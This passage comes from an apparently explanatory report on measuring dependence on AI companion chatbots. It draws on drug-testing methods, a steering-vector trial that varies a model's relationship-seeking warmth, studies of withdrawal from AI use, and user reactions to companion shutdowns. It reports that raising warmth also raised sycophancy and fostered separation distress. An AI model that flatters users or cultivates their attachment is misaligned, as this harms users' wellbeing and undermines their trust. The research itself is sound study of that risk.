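Robinson and Berridge originally meant the theory to explain only drug addiction. They now think it also applies to some behavioural addictions, because gambling cues produce unusually strong responses in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links wanting to the anticipation of a reward and liking to the evaluation of the outcome. Wanting would therefore be strongest in a slot machine player while the reels are spinning. Uncertainty may strengthen wanting, since rats are more attracted to a cue that precedes food half the time than to one that always does.

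The evidence that gambling causes sensitisation is weaker than the evidence that drugs do. Researchers can give a rat cocaine and observe the sensitisation that follows, but a scan of someone who already gambles compulsively can't show whether gambling changed their brain or existing differences made gambling harder to resist. Robinson and Berridge themselves suggest that some people may be especially prone to sensitisation.

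Critics dispute how much of addiction sensitisation explains. Supporters of opponent-process theory believe that each pleasure sets off an unpleasant reaction, which grows with repetition until people take the drug mainly for relief. Some of them accept that sensitisation matters early in an addiction but doubt that it matters later. Robinson and Berridge reply that withdrawal fades within weeks while sensitisation persists, and that many people relapse when they aren't distressed. Habit theorists argue that drug-taking becomes automatic, like lighting a cigarette after a meal. Automatic behaviour is a weaker explanation for finding money and a dealer every day, which takes a lot of thought.

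Other critics deny that addiction is ever compulsive, since addicted people can often resist when they have a good reason to. Robinson and Berridge agree that the urge can be resisted on any one occasion. But someone who feels a strong urge hundreds of times will probably give in at some point, and Robinson and Berridge consider this a form of compulsion.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, so their confidence isn't surprising. There is strong evidence that wanting is separate from liking, but how much this separation contributes to addiction is more open to dispute. The dispute affects what to measure in a companion's users. If wanting is the main problem, testers should measure how strongly a notification draws people back. If relief from distress is the main problem, they should measure how bad people feel when they can't talk to the companion.

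### Setting the strength of a chatbot's warmth

Hannah Rose Kirk and six colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported the four-week trial in the paper *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning a model's displays of personality, emotion, self-disclosure and personal investment that invite the user to form a bond with it.

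To vary this behaviour by degrees, they used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one of the layers. If h is the model's list and v is the vector, the model continues its calculation from

h + λv

The multiplier λ is the dose. At +1 the researchers add the full vector, at −1 they subtract it, and at 0 they leave the model unchanged. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 and applied the vector at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

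To find v, the team had three language models write examples in which a user's message has two possible replies, one relationship-seeking (r₁) and one relationship-avoiding (r₂). A training program then adjusted v to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over nearly 16,000 examples:

−log σ( dβ [ log( π(r₁ | h + dv) / π(r₁ | h) ) − log( π(r₂ | h + dv) / π(r₂ | h) ) ] )

- π is the probability that the model gives to a reply.
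- d is +1 or −1, chosen at random each time.
- β controls how far the steered model departs from the original, and the team set it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The first logarithm inside the square brackets measures how much the vector raises the probability of the warm reply, and the second does the same for the cold one. The quantity shrinks as the warm reply gains on the cold one when d is +1, and as the cold reply gains on the warm one when d is −1. Training therefore produces a single vector that makes the model warmer when added and colder when subtracted.

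Instructing a model to "be warm" would be simpler than steering it, but users can undo the instruction. In simulated conversations, when the user asked for less warmth, the warmth of instructed models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while that of steered models moved by less than 0.25 points. The unsteered model was about as easy to shift as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons leave out this zero dose and compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

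A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. But the vector also raised the model's average sycophancy score, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who talked to the warmer versions probably got more agreement as well as more affection, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

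### Four weeks of daily conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults from a sample matched to the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The political conversations served as the control, but they were debates rather than neutral chat, because the chatbot argued for one side of the issue.

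In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues used this group to distinguish the effects of repeated use from those of a single session.

After every conversation in the main trial, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. On Fridays they answered questions about attachment. For the key question, on separation distress, they rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". At the start and end of the month they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, and said how likely they were to seek companionship, support or social interaction from AI in future. The table gives the average differences between the relationship-seeking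 and relationship-avoiding versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | When | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Reliance | Weekly | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
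| Intention to seek AI companionship | End of the month | +5.8 |

Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the others, but the gap shrank over the month, from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the whole trial, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points in total.

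Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions, from an estimated 1.3 points a week at the coldest setting to 2.5 at the warmest. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline too was faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues consider this combination more worrying than a loss of novelty alone. In a good human relationship, the early excitement also fades, but the sense of connection usually deepens.

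The month of conversations did not measurably improve participants' health. Warmth made no significant difference to emotional or social health. It slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by about 3 points, but this benefit also shrank with time. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.09 standard deviations (p = 0.037). Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed emotional topics had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversation as more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. The comparison with the single-session group is only suggestive, because they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

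### More warmth did not always mean more attachment

The effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all greatest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood, for example, may put people off.

This makes drug-testing methods awkward to copy. Drug testers go well above the treatment dose, where a problem should show more clearly, but the strongest version of a companion might be the one that worries a regulator least. A tester would need to try several strengths around the default setting, and more than the five in this trial to locate the peak with any precision.

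To see where commercial models fall on the curve, the team sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.27 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.39). A typical 2025 chatbot was therefore more relationship-seeking than the unsteered Llama but still below the level at which attachment peaked, so making it somewhat more relationship-seeking might have increased attachment.

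The comparison is approximate because the messages came from the collection the team had built for the steering vector, and a reply to a single message is weak evidence about a month of use. The trend may also not have continued. In the 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, some developers' newer models showed far fewer companion-like faults than their older ones, while other developers' models hardly changed.

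### Sadness at parting as a measure of wanting

The claim that wanting rose while liking fell depends heavily on the weekly question about sadness. Most of the rise came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant losing the chatbot permanently, not just until Monday as it had on the first three Fridays. Participants may have become more attached, or they may have been answering effectively a different question. Researchers could find out by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that they could keep the chatbot after the trial.

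Warmth still had an effect on either reading, because people were sadder about losing a warm chatbot than a cold one. Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" to mean a pull toward a reward, which a cue can trigger and which the person may not notice. Sadness after losing the reward is different from wanting in this sense, and is closer to the distress that opponent-process theorists emphasise.

Sadness is also a normal sign of attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology, such as a favourite app or voice assistant, but less than that of a beloved pet. Few people would treat grief for a pet as evidence of addiction.

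The question about future companionship is closer to wanting. Participants answered the same question before the trial and on the final Friday, so the coming loss of the chatbot may have affected this result too, though the difference of 5.8 points adjusts for each person's first answer. In the single-session group, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to this answer a month later, which suggests that repeated use matters. But the question was about intentions toward AI in general, and nobody checked whether participants acted on them.

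Some of the strongest signs of a gap between liking and wanting come from comparisons between people. Participants who started with worse social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, but expressed more interest in future AI companionship. This suggests that low liking scores in this group would offer little reassurance. It isn't evidence that the trial changed these participants, since lonely people may want company from any source.

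### The goodbye test

Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reported feelings. After the final survey, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered a choice between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time.

About 44% chose to say goodbye. They averaged 65.6 for separation distress, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye, so the sadness ratings do correspond to what people choose to do. The goodbye rate was highest with moderately warm versions but also high with the coldest one, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant (p = 0.389).

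The researchers suspect that people said goodbye to the coldest version because they were curious how such a formal system would respond. After doing so, 15.8% felt more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test, because curiosity may then also account for some of the goodbyes at the other end of the scale.

Politeness probably explains some of the other goodbyes, since 28% of the single-session group said goodbye to a chatbot they had met less than an hour earlier. The higher rate after a month could reflect attachment, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation, and those who stay to the end may be unusually conscientious. A goodbye is also a single act that ends the contact, whereas a test of wanting would offer people more conversations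 and count how many they accepted.

### Counting people who wanted more and liked less

Averages can't show whether the same people wanted the chatbot more and liked it less, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by ratings of likeability and engagement, then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
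|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Wanting fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% of participants in the top right cell are those the paper describes as showing signals of dependency formation. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. If every trend were random, with rises and falls equally common, about a quarter of participants would end up in each cell. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants, and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% (0.682 × 0.425) would show both. The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

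The comparison between versions is more informative, because random noise should affect each version equally. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be harmed. If p₁ is the proportion harmed among people exposed and p₀ the proportion among people not exposed, then

number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

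If 5% of people on a painkiller get an ulcer and 3% of other people do, the difference is 0.02 and the number needed to harm is 50. A smaller number means a greater risk.

The number was 20 for relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Given the overall rate of 23.4%, this corresponds to rates of roughly 26% and 21%, respectively. The number was 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 12 for people who had both a relationship-seeking version and emotional conversations compared with those who had neither.

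These numbers are less precise than they look. A rough calculation from the reported p-value gives the first one a 95% interval from about 10 to well over 100. The tests were also one-sided, so they tested only for an increase in risk. Drug testers use one-sided tests too, so this isn't improper in itself, but it halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. In a two-sided test, the p-value for emotional conversations would rise from 0.037 to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other two results would still be significant.

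Calling a pair of trends "harm" also overstates what they show. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, not its size, as three hypothetical participants illustrate.

| Participant | Liking, first to last week | Sadness, first to last week | Counted as a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71 to 70 | 10 to 12 | Yes |
| Dev | 80 to 60 | 20 to 70 | Yes |
| Elif | 70 to 71 | 20 to 70 | No |

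The method counts Cora the same as Dev, even though she has barely changed. It doesn't count Elif, even though her wanting has risen sharply while her liking has stayed almost level, as with the drinkers in the ten-year study. The method can therefore overstate the problem and miss some of the people who best fit the theory.

Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by also comparing the size of the gap between each person's two trends. The gap was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger in the companionship conditions. This is better evidence than the count of cases because it doesn't depend on which side of zero a small change falls. But it still uses sadness to measure wanting, and part of the gap comes from the warm versions starting with higher ratings, which had further to fall.

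### From paid volunteers to a test of a product

Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes over the month. Some people spend that long with a companion in an evening. The researchers also scheduled the conversations and paid participants to take part, so nobody could stay up too late talking or try to cut down and fail. The trial could therefore detect some early signs of dependence, but not compulsive use.

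Kirk and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they used an open-weight model much smaller than the leading systems. They don't know whether unpaid users would keep using the less warm versions long enough to grow to like them. They also note that severe dependence means continuing to use something despite harm, whereas they found only a lack of benefit. They suspect that any damage comes from heavy use crowding out healthier activities, which ten minutes a day is unlikely to do. A study of the general public may also miss effects on a few very vulnerable users.

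Human abuse potential (HAP) studies select experienced users, but this trial did not. Only 4% of participants had been using AI daily for companionship, support or social interaction. Heavy users of AI in general scored 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on the wish for future companionship. A sample of experienced users would therefore probably score higher overall. The difference between warm and cold versions might not be larger, though. The trial included 104 tests for groups that were especially sensitive to companion-like conversations, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing.

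*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets a higher standard for showing that people are attached to a machine. Researchers should continue a study until the novelty has worn off, which may take months, and record how often people seek contact. They should also interrupt that contact and ask people whether the relationship matters to them. The Kirk trial measured people's feelings and ended their access, but did not record voluntary contact. Other research has similar gaps. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review which found that the 12 studies it covered did not demonstrate either true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

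Kirk and colleagues released their paper in December 2025. A year later, it appears to have no journal version, replication or direct reply, so the main evidence that liking and wanting diverge in chatbot users still comes from one team and one model.

A product test could keep the random assignment and the repeated ratings but add a period of free use. Suppose researchers gave experienced users one of two versions of Wren, the imaginary companion, identical except that one sends a message every evening. For the first four weeks, everyone would have the same short daily sessions. For the next eight, they could talk to Wren as much or as little as they liked, without being paid for it. Participants would rate their enjoyment after each conversation. They would also get phone prompts at random moments, and just after some of the evening messages, to rate how much they wanted to talk to Wren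 right then.

If enjoyment fell from 70 to 65 in both groups, while daily use rose from 20 minutes to 45 only among people who got the messages, the messages would be increasing wanting without increasing liking. This would be much stronger evidence than sadness on a Friday, because people would be spending their own time. Before starting, the researchers would have to choose the main measure and the smallest difference that matters, as drug testers do. The test would take 12 weeks, and Wren's maker might change the product several times during it. A regulator could therefore realistically require the test for a new companion or a major redesign, but not for every update.

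## Measuring what happens when access ends

People sometimes keep taking a drug mainly because they feel ill when they stop. Drug makers therefore test what happens after the last dose, and researchers could similarly test what happens when people lose access to an AI companion. Companies have already run uncontrolled versions of this experiment by changing or shutting down companions that people were attached to. The results are hard to interpret because grief for a lost companion can look much like withdrawal.

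### How drug testers look for withdrawal

For animal studies, the FDA recommends at least four weeks of stable doses that produce about the same blood levels as treatment does in people. Researchers then stop the drug, preferably all at once. They start observing the animals several days beforehand to establish a baseline, and continue every day for at least a week after stopping the drug or until it has left the body. They score behaviour against a checklist for that class of drug. The study is valid only if animals coming off a known drug of abuse show more withdrawal signs than animals that received an inactive substance.

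Withdrawal checklists differ from drug to drug because withdrawal often reverses a drug's effects. Opioids cause constipation, and stopping them can cause diarrhoea. Benzodiazepines are sedatives, and stopping them can cause hyperactivity and seizures. By the same logic, someone who uses a companion to calm down at bedtime might become agitated and sleep badly without it. Testers should write down such predictions before access ends, because almost any bad week after that can be mistaken for withdrawal.

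At the end of an efficacy trial in people, investigators stop the drug and monitor patients for at least five half-lives, by which time about 3% of the drug remains in the body. Patients complete a withdrawal scale and keep a daily diary, and investigators may take blood samples to see whether symptoms follow the falling level of the drug. An AI companion leaves nothing in the blood to measure, so researchers would have to learn from early trials how long to monitor users after access ends.

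Patients may also complete a scale for their original illness to detect rebound, which is the return of the problem the drug was treating, sometimes in a worse form. If someone stops taking a sleeping pill and can't sleep, that may be the old insomnia. If they also have a tremor they never had before, withdrawal is the better explanation.

Suppose a user named Finn rates his loneliness at 70 out of 100 before he tries a companion and 50 while he uses it. If it returns to 70 when he stops, his original problem has come back, and a regulator who counted this as withdrawal would be penalising the companion for having helped. If it rises to 85 for a week, it has rebounded past its original level, which is more worrying. If he also becomes restless and loses sleep, though he slept well before he used the companion, he may be in withdrawal.

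For most existing users, nobody recorded how lonely they were before they started using the companion. Researchers could follow new users from before their first conversation, or include users who were never lonely. Similarly, when stopping a drug could endanger patients, the FDA may recommend a separate study in healthy volunteers, who have no illness that could return.

### Giving up AI, social media and phones

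Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a monitored stop for AI, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and they checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. They also saw more people in person, and some said they asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state did not change significantly.

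People in withdrawal should feel worse, so this result is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT. It is much less informative about companions. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Everyone had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found stopping hardest. The main outcomes did not include craving or sleep. Zhao and colleagues also averaged emotional state over the whole period, so two or three bad days at the start would have barely changed the result.

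One of their findings doesn't fit a simple drug model. Dependence on a drug generally increases with the dose, but the change in loneliness was unrelated to how long people used AI each day. It was larger among people who had held an account for longer.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) offers a better way to record craving. Ten South Korean knowledge workers, selected for frequent use and dependency, gave up language models for four days and recorded each urge to use one in an online diary. They made 200 entries, about five per person per day. The study had no control group, and an urge to use ChatGPT at work may reflect a need to finish a task rather than craving. Companion users could keep the same diary and also note whether they wanted the companion itself or just someone to talk to.

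Researchers have run many more trials on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, reaches the conclusion in its title. It also describes an earlier review in which depression symptoms fell in five of seven trials, though results for complete abstinence were inconsistent. In *Am I Happier Without You?*, Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) describe the research on social media breaks and well-being as mixed. Zhao's team cites a 2025 study by Castelo and colleagues, which reported that blocking mobile internet on phones improved attention, mental health and well-being.

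Some of these benefits may come from participants' expectations. Most trials compare people who stop with people who carry on as usual, and both groups can guess what the researchers hope to find. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* gave its control group an alternative activity for this reason. Abstinence can also cause harm unrelated to craving. People who leave social media can lose information and support from their communities, according to *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*.

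On average, people who give up these products do not look like people coming off an addictive drug, but they could still go through withdrawal. A smoker may also feel better a month after quitting, despite a miserable first week. Trials that measure mood only at the end would miss a week like that, and an average can hide a small group who do badly.

### What happened when companies changed companions

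In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and its companions began asking users to change the subject when they attempted it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023.

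| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the increase. But the researchers accept that the study can't establish causation. The number of posts quadrupled, perhaps because upset people were more likely to write, so 0.65% is not the proportion of users in distress. Nobody measured the same people's health before and after. In late March, Replika let users who had joined before February restore their old companions, but the data end in February, so they can't show whether this relieved anyone's distress.

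In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many users found unusually warm, from ChatGPT. It restored the model after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts on X from 6,270 accounts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

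Wu sensibly makes no inferences about users' psychological states. The accounts averaged ten posts each, as one would expect in a campaign, and the data omit people who switched to a newer model without complaint. Posting peaked around the old model's retirement and then gradually declined, which would fit grief, withdrawal or a failed campaign.

Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 on 25 November 2025. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some people described the ban as "absolute hell", though the researchers considered it necessary. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. One user said the app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction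 shut them out. Another said they had a panic attack when they woke to find a site down. These accounts show that some reactions were severe, but not how common such reactions were, and the researchers could not verify anyone's age.

The ban could have produced much better evidence. It had an exact date and an age limit, so researchers could have compared the sleep, mood and social contact of 17-year-olds who lost access with those of 18-year-olds who kept it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age, which would have made the comparison imperfect. But the number who did so would also have indicated how badly they wanted to return. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

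Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026. In December the company said the service would keep running under a new owner, but that under-18s' accounts would not transfer. Adult users therefore have not yet gone through a shutdown that researchers could study.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies related to companions being changed or lost. Users reported anxiety, insomnia and reactions resembling withdrawal, but these findings came largely from their own accounts rather than clinical diagnoses or standard scales. For example, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) classed teenagers' sadness and anxiety when they tried to quit as withdrawal, though the same posts could support a different label.

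### Telling grief from withdrawal

A bereaved person may sleep badly, think constantly about the person they have lost and long to speak to them again. Someone who has given up a drug may have similar symptoms, centred on the drug. Both would score high on a questionnaire that covers only sleep, mood and longing. Researchers could distinguish grief from withdrawal more reliably by changing the conditions of the loss.

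| Condition or observation | Expected if mainly withdrawal | Expected if mainly grief |
|---|---|---|
| A short break, with the companion's return guaranteed | Distress begins soon | Mild distress |
| A new companion that is equally warm | Substantial relief | Little relief |
| Full access, but the companion's personality has changed | Mild distress | Strong distress |
| Course of the distress | Early peak, then decline | Waves, often after reminders |

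No single row is decisive, because people also miss a partner who is away for a week, and reminders can trigger grief as well as craving. The second row is the most useful. It tests whether a substitute relieves the distress, as early tests of new opioids did in dependent animals. If any warm chatbot relieves it, the user probably misses a type of experience, whereas a user who finds relief only in the old companion misses that particular character.

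The Replika episode looks more like grief by this standard, because users could still talk to their companions as much as they liked. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an update. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if the companion became cold, 39 if it became cold but users could restore the old version, and 8 if nothing changed. Being able to get the companion back seems to reduce the mourning users expect.

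The protests over GPT-4o also resemble grief, since users objected to losing one model even though ChatGPT still offered others. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as a grief reaction, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) places them in research on "technology bereavement". But users might also reject a colder companion as a heroin user rejects a weak painkiller, because it supplies too little of what they want. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that the replacement supplied as much of whatever users valued. The first paper's title suggests that the newer models were no less empathetic, but users may have valued humour, flattery or familiarity instead.

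Outages are closer to a test of withdrawal than of grief, because the companion usually comes back unchanged. The panic attack over an unavailable site therefore fits withdrawal better, although the user may not have known that the site would return.

Grief and compulsion can occur together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to move towards acceptance. One user kept loading archived conversations into a chatbot to bring a companion back, but the attempts failed, and the user described being addicted to the cycle.

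### A trial of stopping

A feasible trial would enrol adults who use a companion most days, exclude anyone in a mental health crisis, and record two weeks of normal use. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of three groups for four weeks:

- The pause group stops completely.
- The reduction group cuts its usual minutes by a quarter each week and reaches zero in the fourth.
- The third group continues as normal.

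The provider would preserve every companion and its memory, and participants would know this. This would make the trial safer and reduce grief over a permanent loss. Such grief may have affected the final sadness ratings in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Participants would rate their craving and mood from 0 to 100 at random moments each day, and report how long they had spent with other people. A wristband could record sleep. Researchers would also need to track participants' use of other chatbots, because someone who moves to a rival app hasn't stopped using AI companions.

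After two weeks, half of the pause group would get an unfamiliar companion of similar warmth to test the second row of the table. At the end, everyone would regain access, and researchers would record how quickly people returned and whether they used the companion more than before.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

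n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If d is 0.4, n is 98. Zhao's team lost 20% of its participants, and allowing for the same loss raises the figure to 123 per group, or about 370 in total. The comparison within the pause group would have only about 49 people on each side, so it could reliably detect only larger differences, of about 0.57 standard deviations.

Participants will know they have stopped, which could affect their ratings. A fourth group could therefore give up a harmless pleasure, such as a music app. If companion users craved their companions no more than this group craved the music app, a regulator would have little reason to worry.

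The trial also needs stopping rules. If a participant reports suicidal thoughts, researchers should restore access and have a clinician call at once. They should also restore access for anyone who asks, whose mood stays 30 points below its usual level for three days, or who sleeps less than four hours on three nights in a row. Nobody should lose pay because their access was restored. An independent board should review the data regularly and end the pause for everyone if serious problems are clearly more common in the group without access. The exact thresholds are judgments that clinicians would need to settle before the trial begins.

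Researchers must keep people who leave the pause early in the analysis, and should count the need to restore their access as a result. If the ten most distressed participants get their companions back on day three and are then dropped from the data, the pause group will look calm by day 14 because the people who suffered most are missing.

### Whether the difference matters to a regulator

The difference between grief and withdrawal hardly matters for a rule about shutdowns, because in either case a company can give notice, let people save their conversations and avoid ending access overnight. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after suddenly losing a digital support service may be an expected response, and may also be a consumer protection issue. Reducing access gradually might ease withdrawal but prolong grief, which is one reason to include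 it in the trial.

The difference between grief and withdrawal matters more when a regulator decides whether to restrict a product that is still running. Grief shows only that people were attached to a companion. Withdrawal is stronger evidence of dependence, but the beta-blocker example shows that it isn't conclusive. The FDA wants to know about withdrawal partly so that labels can include advice on whether to reduce the dose gradually.

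The most relevant evidence would come from people who already want to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes the account of a user who talked to chatbots into the early morning before work and had wanted to quit for a long time before managing to. Researchers could recruit people in that position, count how many return to chatbots, and ask what they felt just beforehand. If people return because their distress is unbearable, that should concern regulators, whether the distress is grief or withdrawal.

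## Detecting compulsive use after release

Pre-release tests are too small to detect rare harms. A companion that seriously harms one user in a thousand would harm 10,000 people if ten million used it, but a study of 47 people, the size of the esmethadone trial, would have less than a 5% chance of including even one case. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance, and they couldn't tell from one case whether the companion caused the harm.

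The tests also exclude many of the most vulnerable people and usually finish within weeks, while some of the drinkers in the ten-year study took years to develop a disorder. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale.

### What drug regulators watch

Besides surveys, poison centres and internet forums, the FDA draws on reports of abuse in its adverse event database, the company's safety files and the World Health Organization's VigiBase. Medical examiners record deaths, and police laboratories detect diversion, the movement of a medicine from legal supply to people without a prescription. The FDA expects companies to state the limitations of each source and, where feasible, to include data on comparable products.

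Some of these records have counterparts for AI companions. A child using an adult's account resembles diversion, and school surveys could include questions about companions as easily as about cannabis. But poison centres have no equivalent, because people don't call an emergency line after spending most of the night talking to a chatbot, and no blood test can link a lost job to companion use.

Complaints about compulsive use are easy to collect but hard to compare across apps. Suppose an app with 20 million users receives 200 complaints, and another with 500,000 users receives 50. The second has fewer complaints but ten times the rate (100 per million users, compared with 10). Even the rate can mislead, since a news story about one app may prompt its users to complain.

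According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, AI companies rarely define addiction in measurable terms or monitor their platforms for it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questionnaires, a few studies of usage data, and what users write online.

### How questionnaires measure dependence

Many questionnaires start from the work of the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who divided behavioural addiction into six components:

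- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other activities.
- Relapse: the person tries to cut down and fails.

Researchers usually write one or two items for each component of addiction, often by changing a few words in an older scale. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted a Facebook addiction scale in *How AI Companionship Develops*. Their tolerance item was "I find myself feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more". For withdrawal, users rated whether they could see themselves becoming restless or troubled if they were prohibited from using their companion.

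Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven such instruments and warned of circular reasoning. If researchers take their items from a smartphone addiction scale, high scores will look like smartphone addiction whatever the users' problem is. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) drew on psychiatric criteria for gaming, while *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* took items on craving from a questionnaire about close relationships and replaced the partner with AI. The second approach may be better at detecting attachment, which isn't necessarily compulsive.

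Two examples show how much the scales differ. For *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college students*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 students who considered themselves highly dependent on AI. They then wrote 51 items covering eight dimensions, gave them to 547 students and used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, to arrive at 20 items in four groups. The same structure fitted a new sample of 687 students reasonably well. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, described in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, is much shorter.

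| | Chen and colleagues' scale | AI Chatbot Dependence Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20, rated 1 to 6 | 8, rated 1 to 7 |
| Scores | Uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification, negative impact | One total |
| Typical content | Unpleasant feelings when a server crashes or time runs out | Anxiety without chatbots, excessive trust in their answers |
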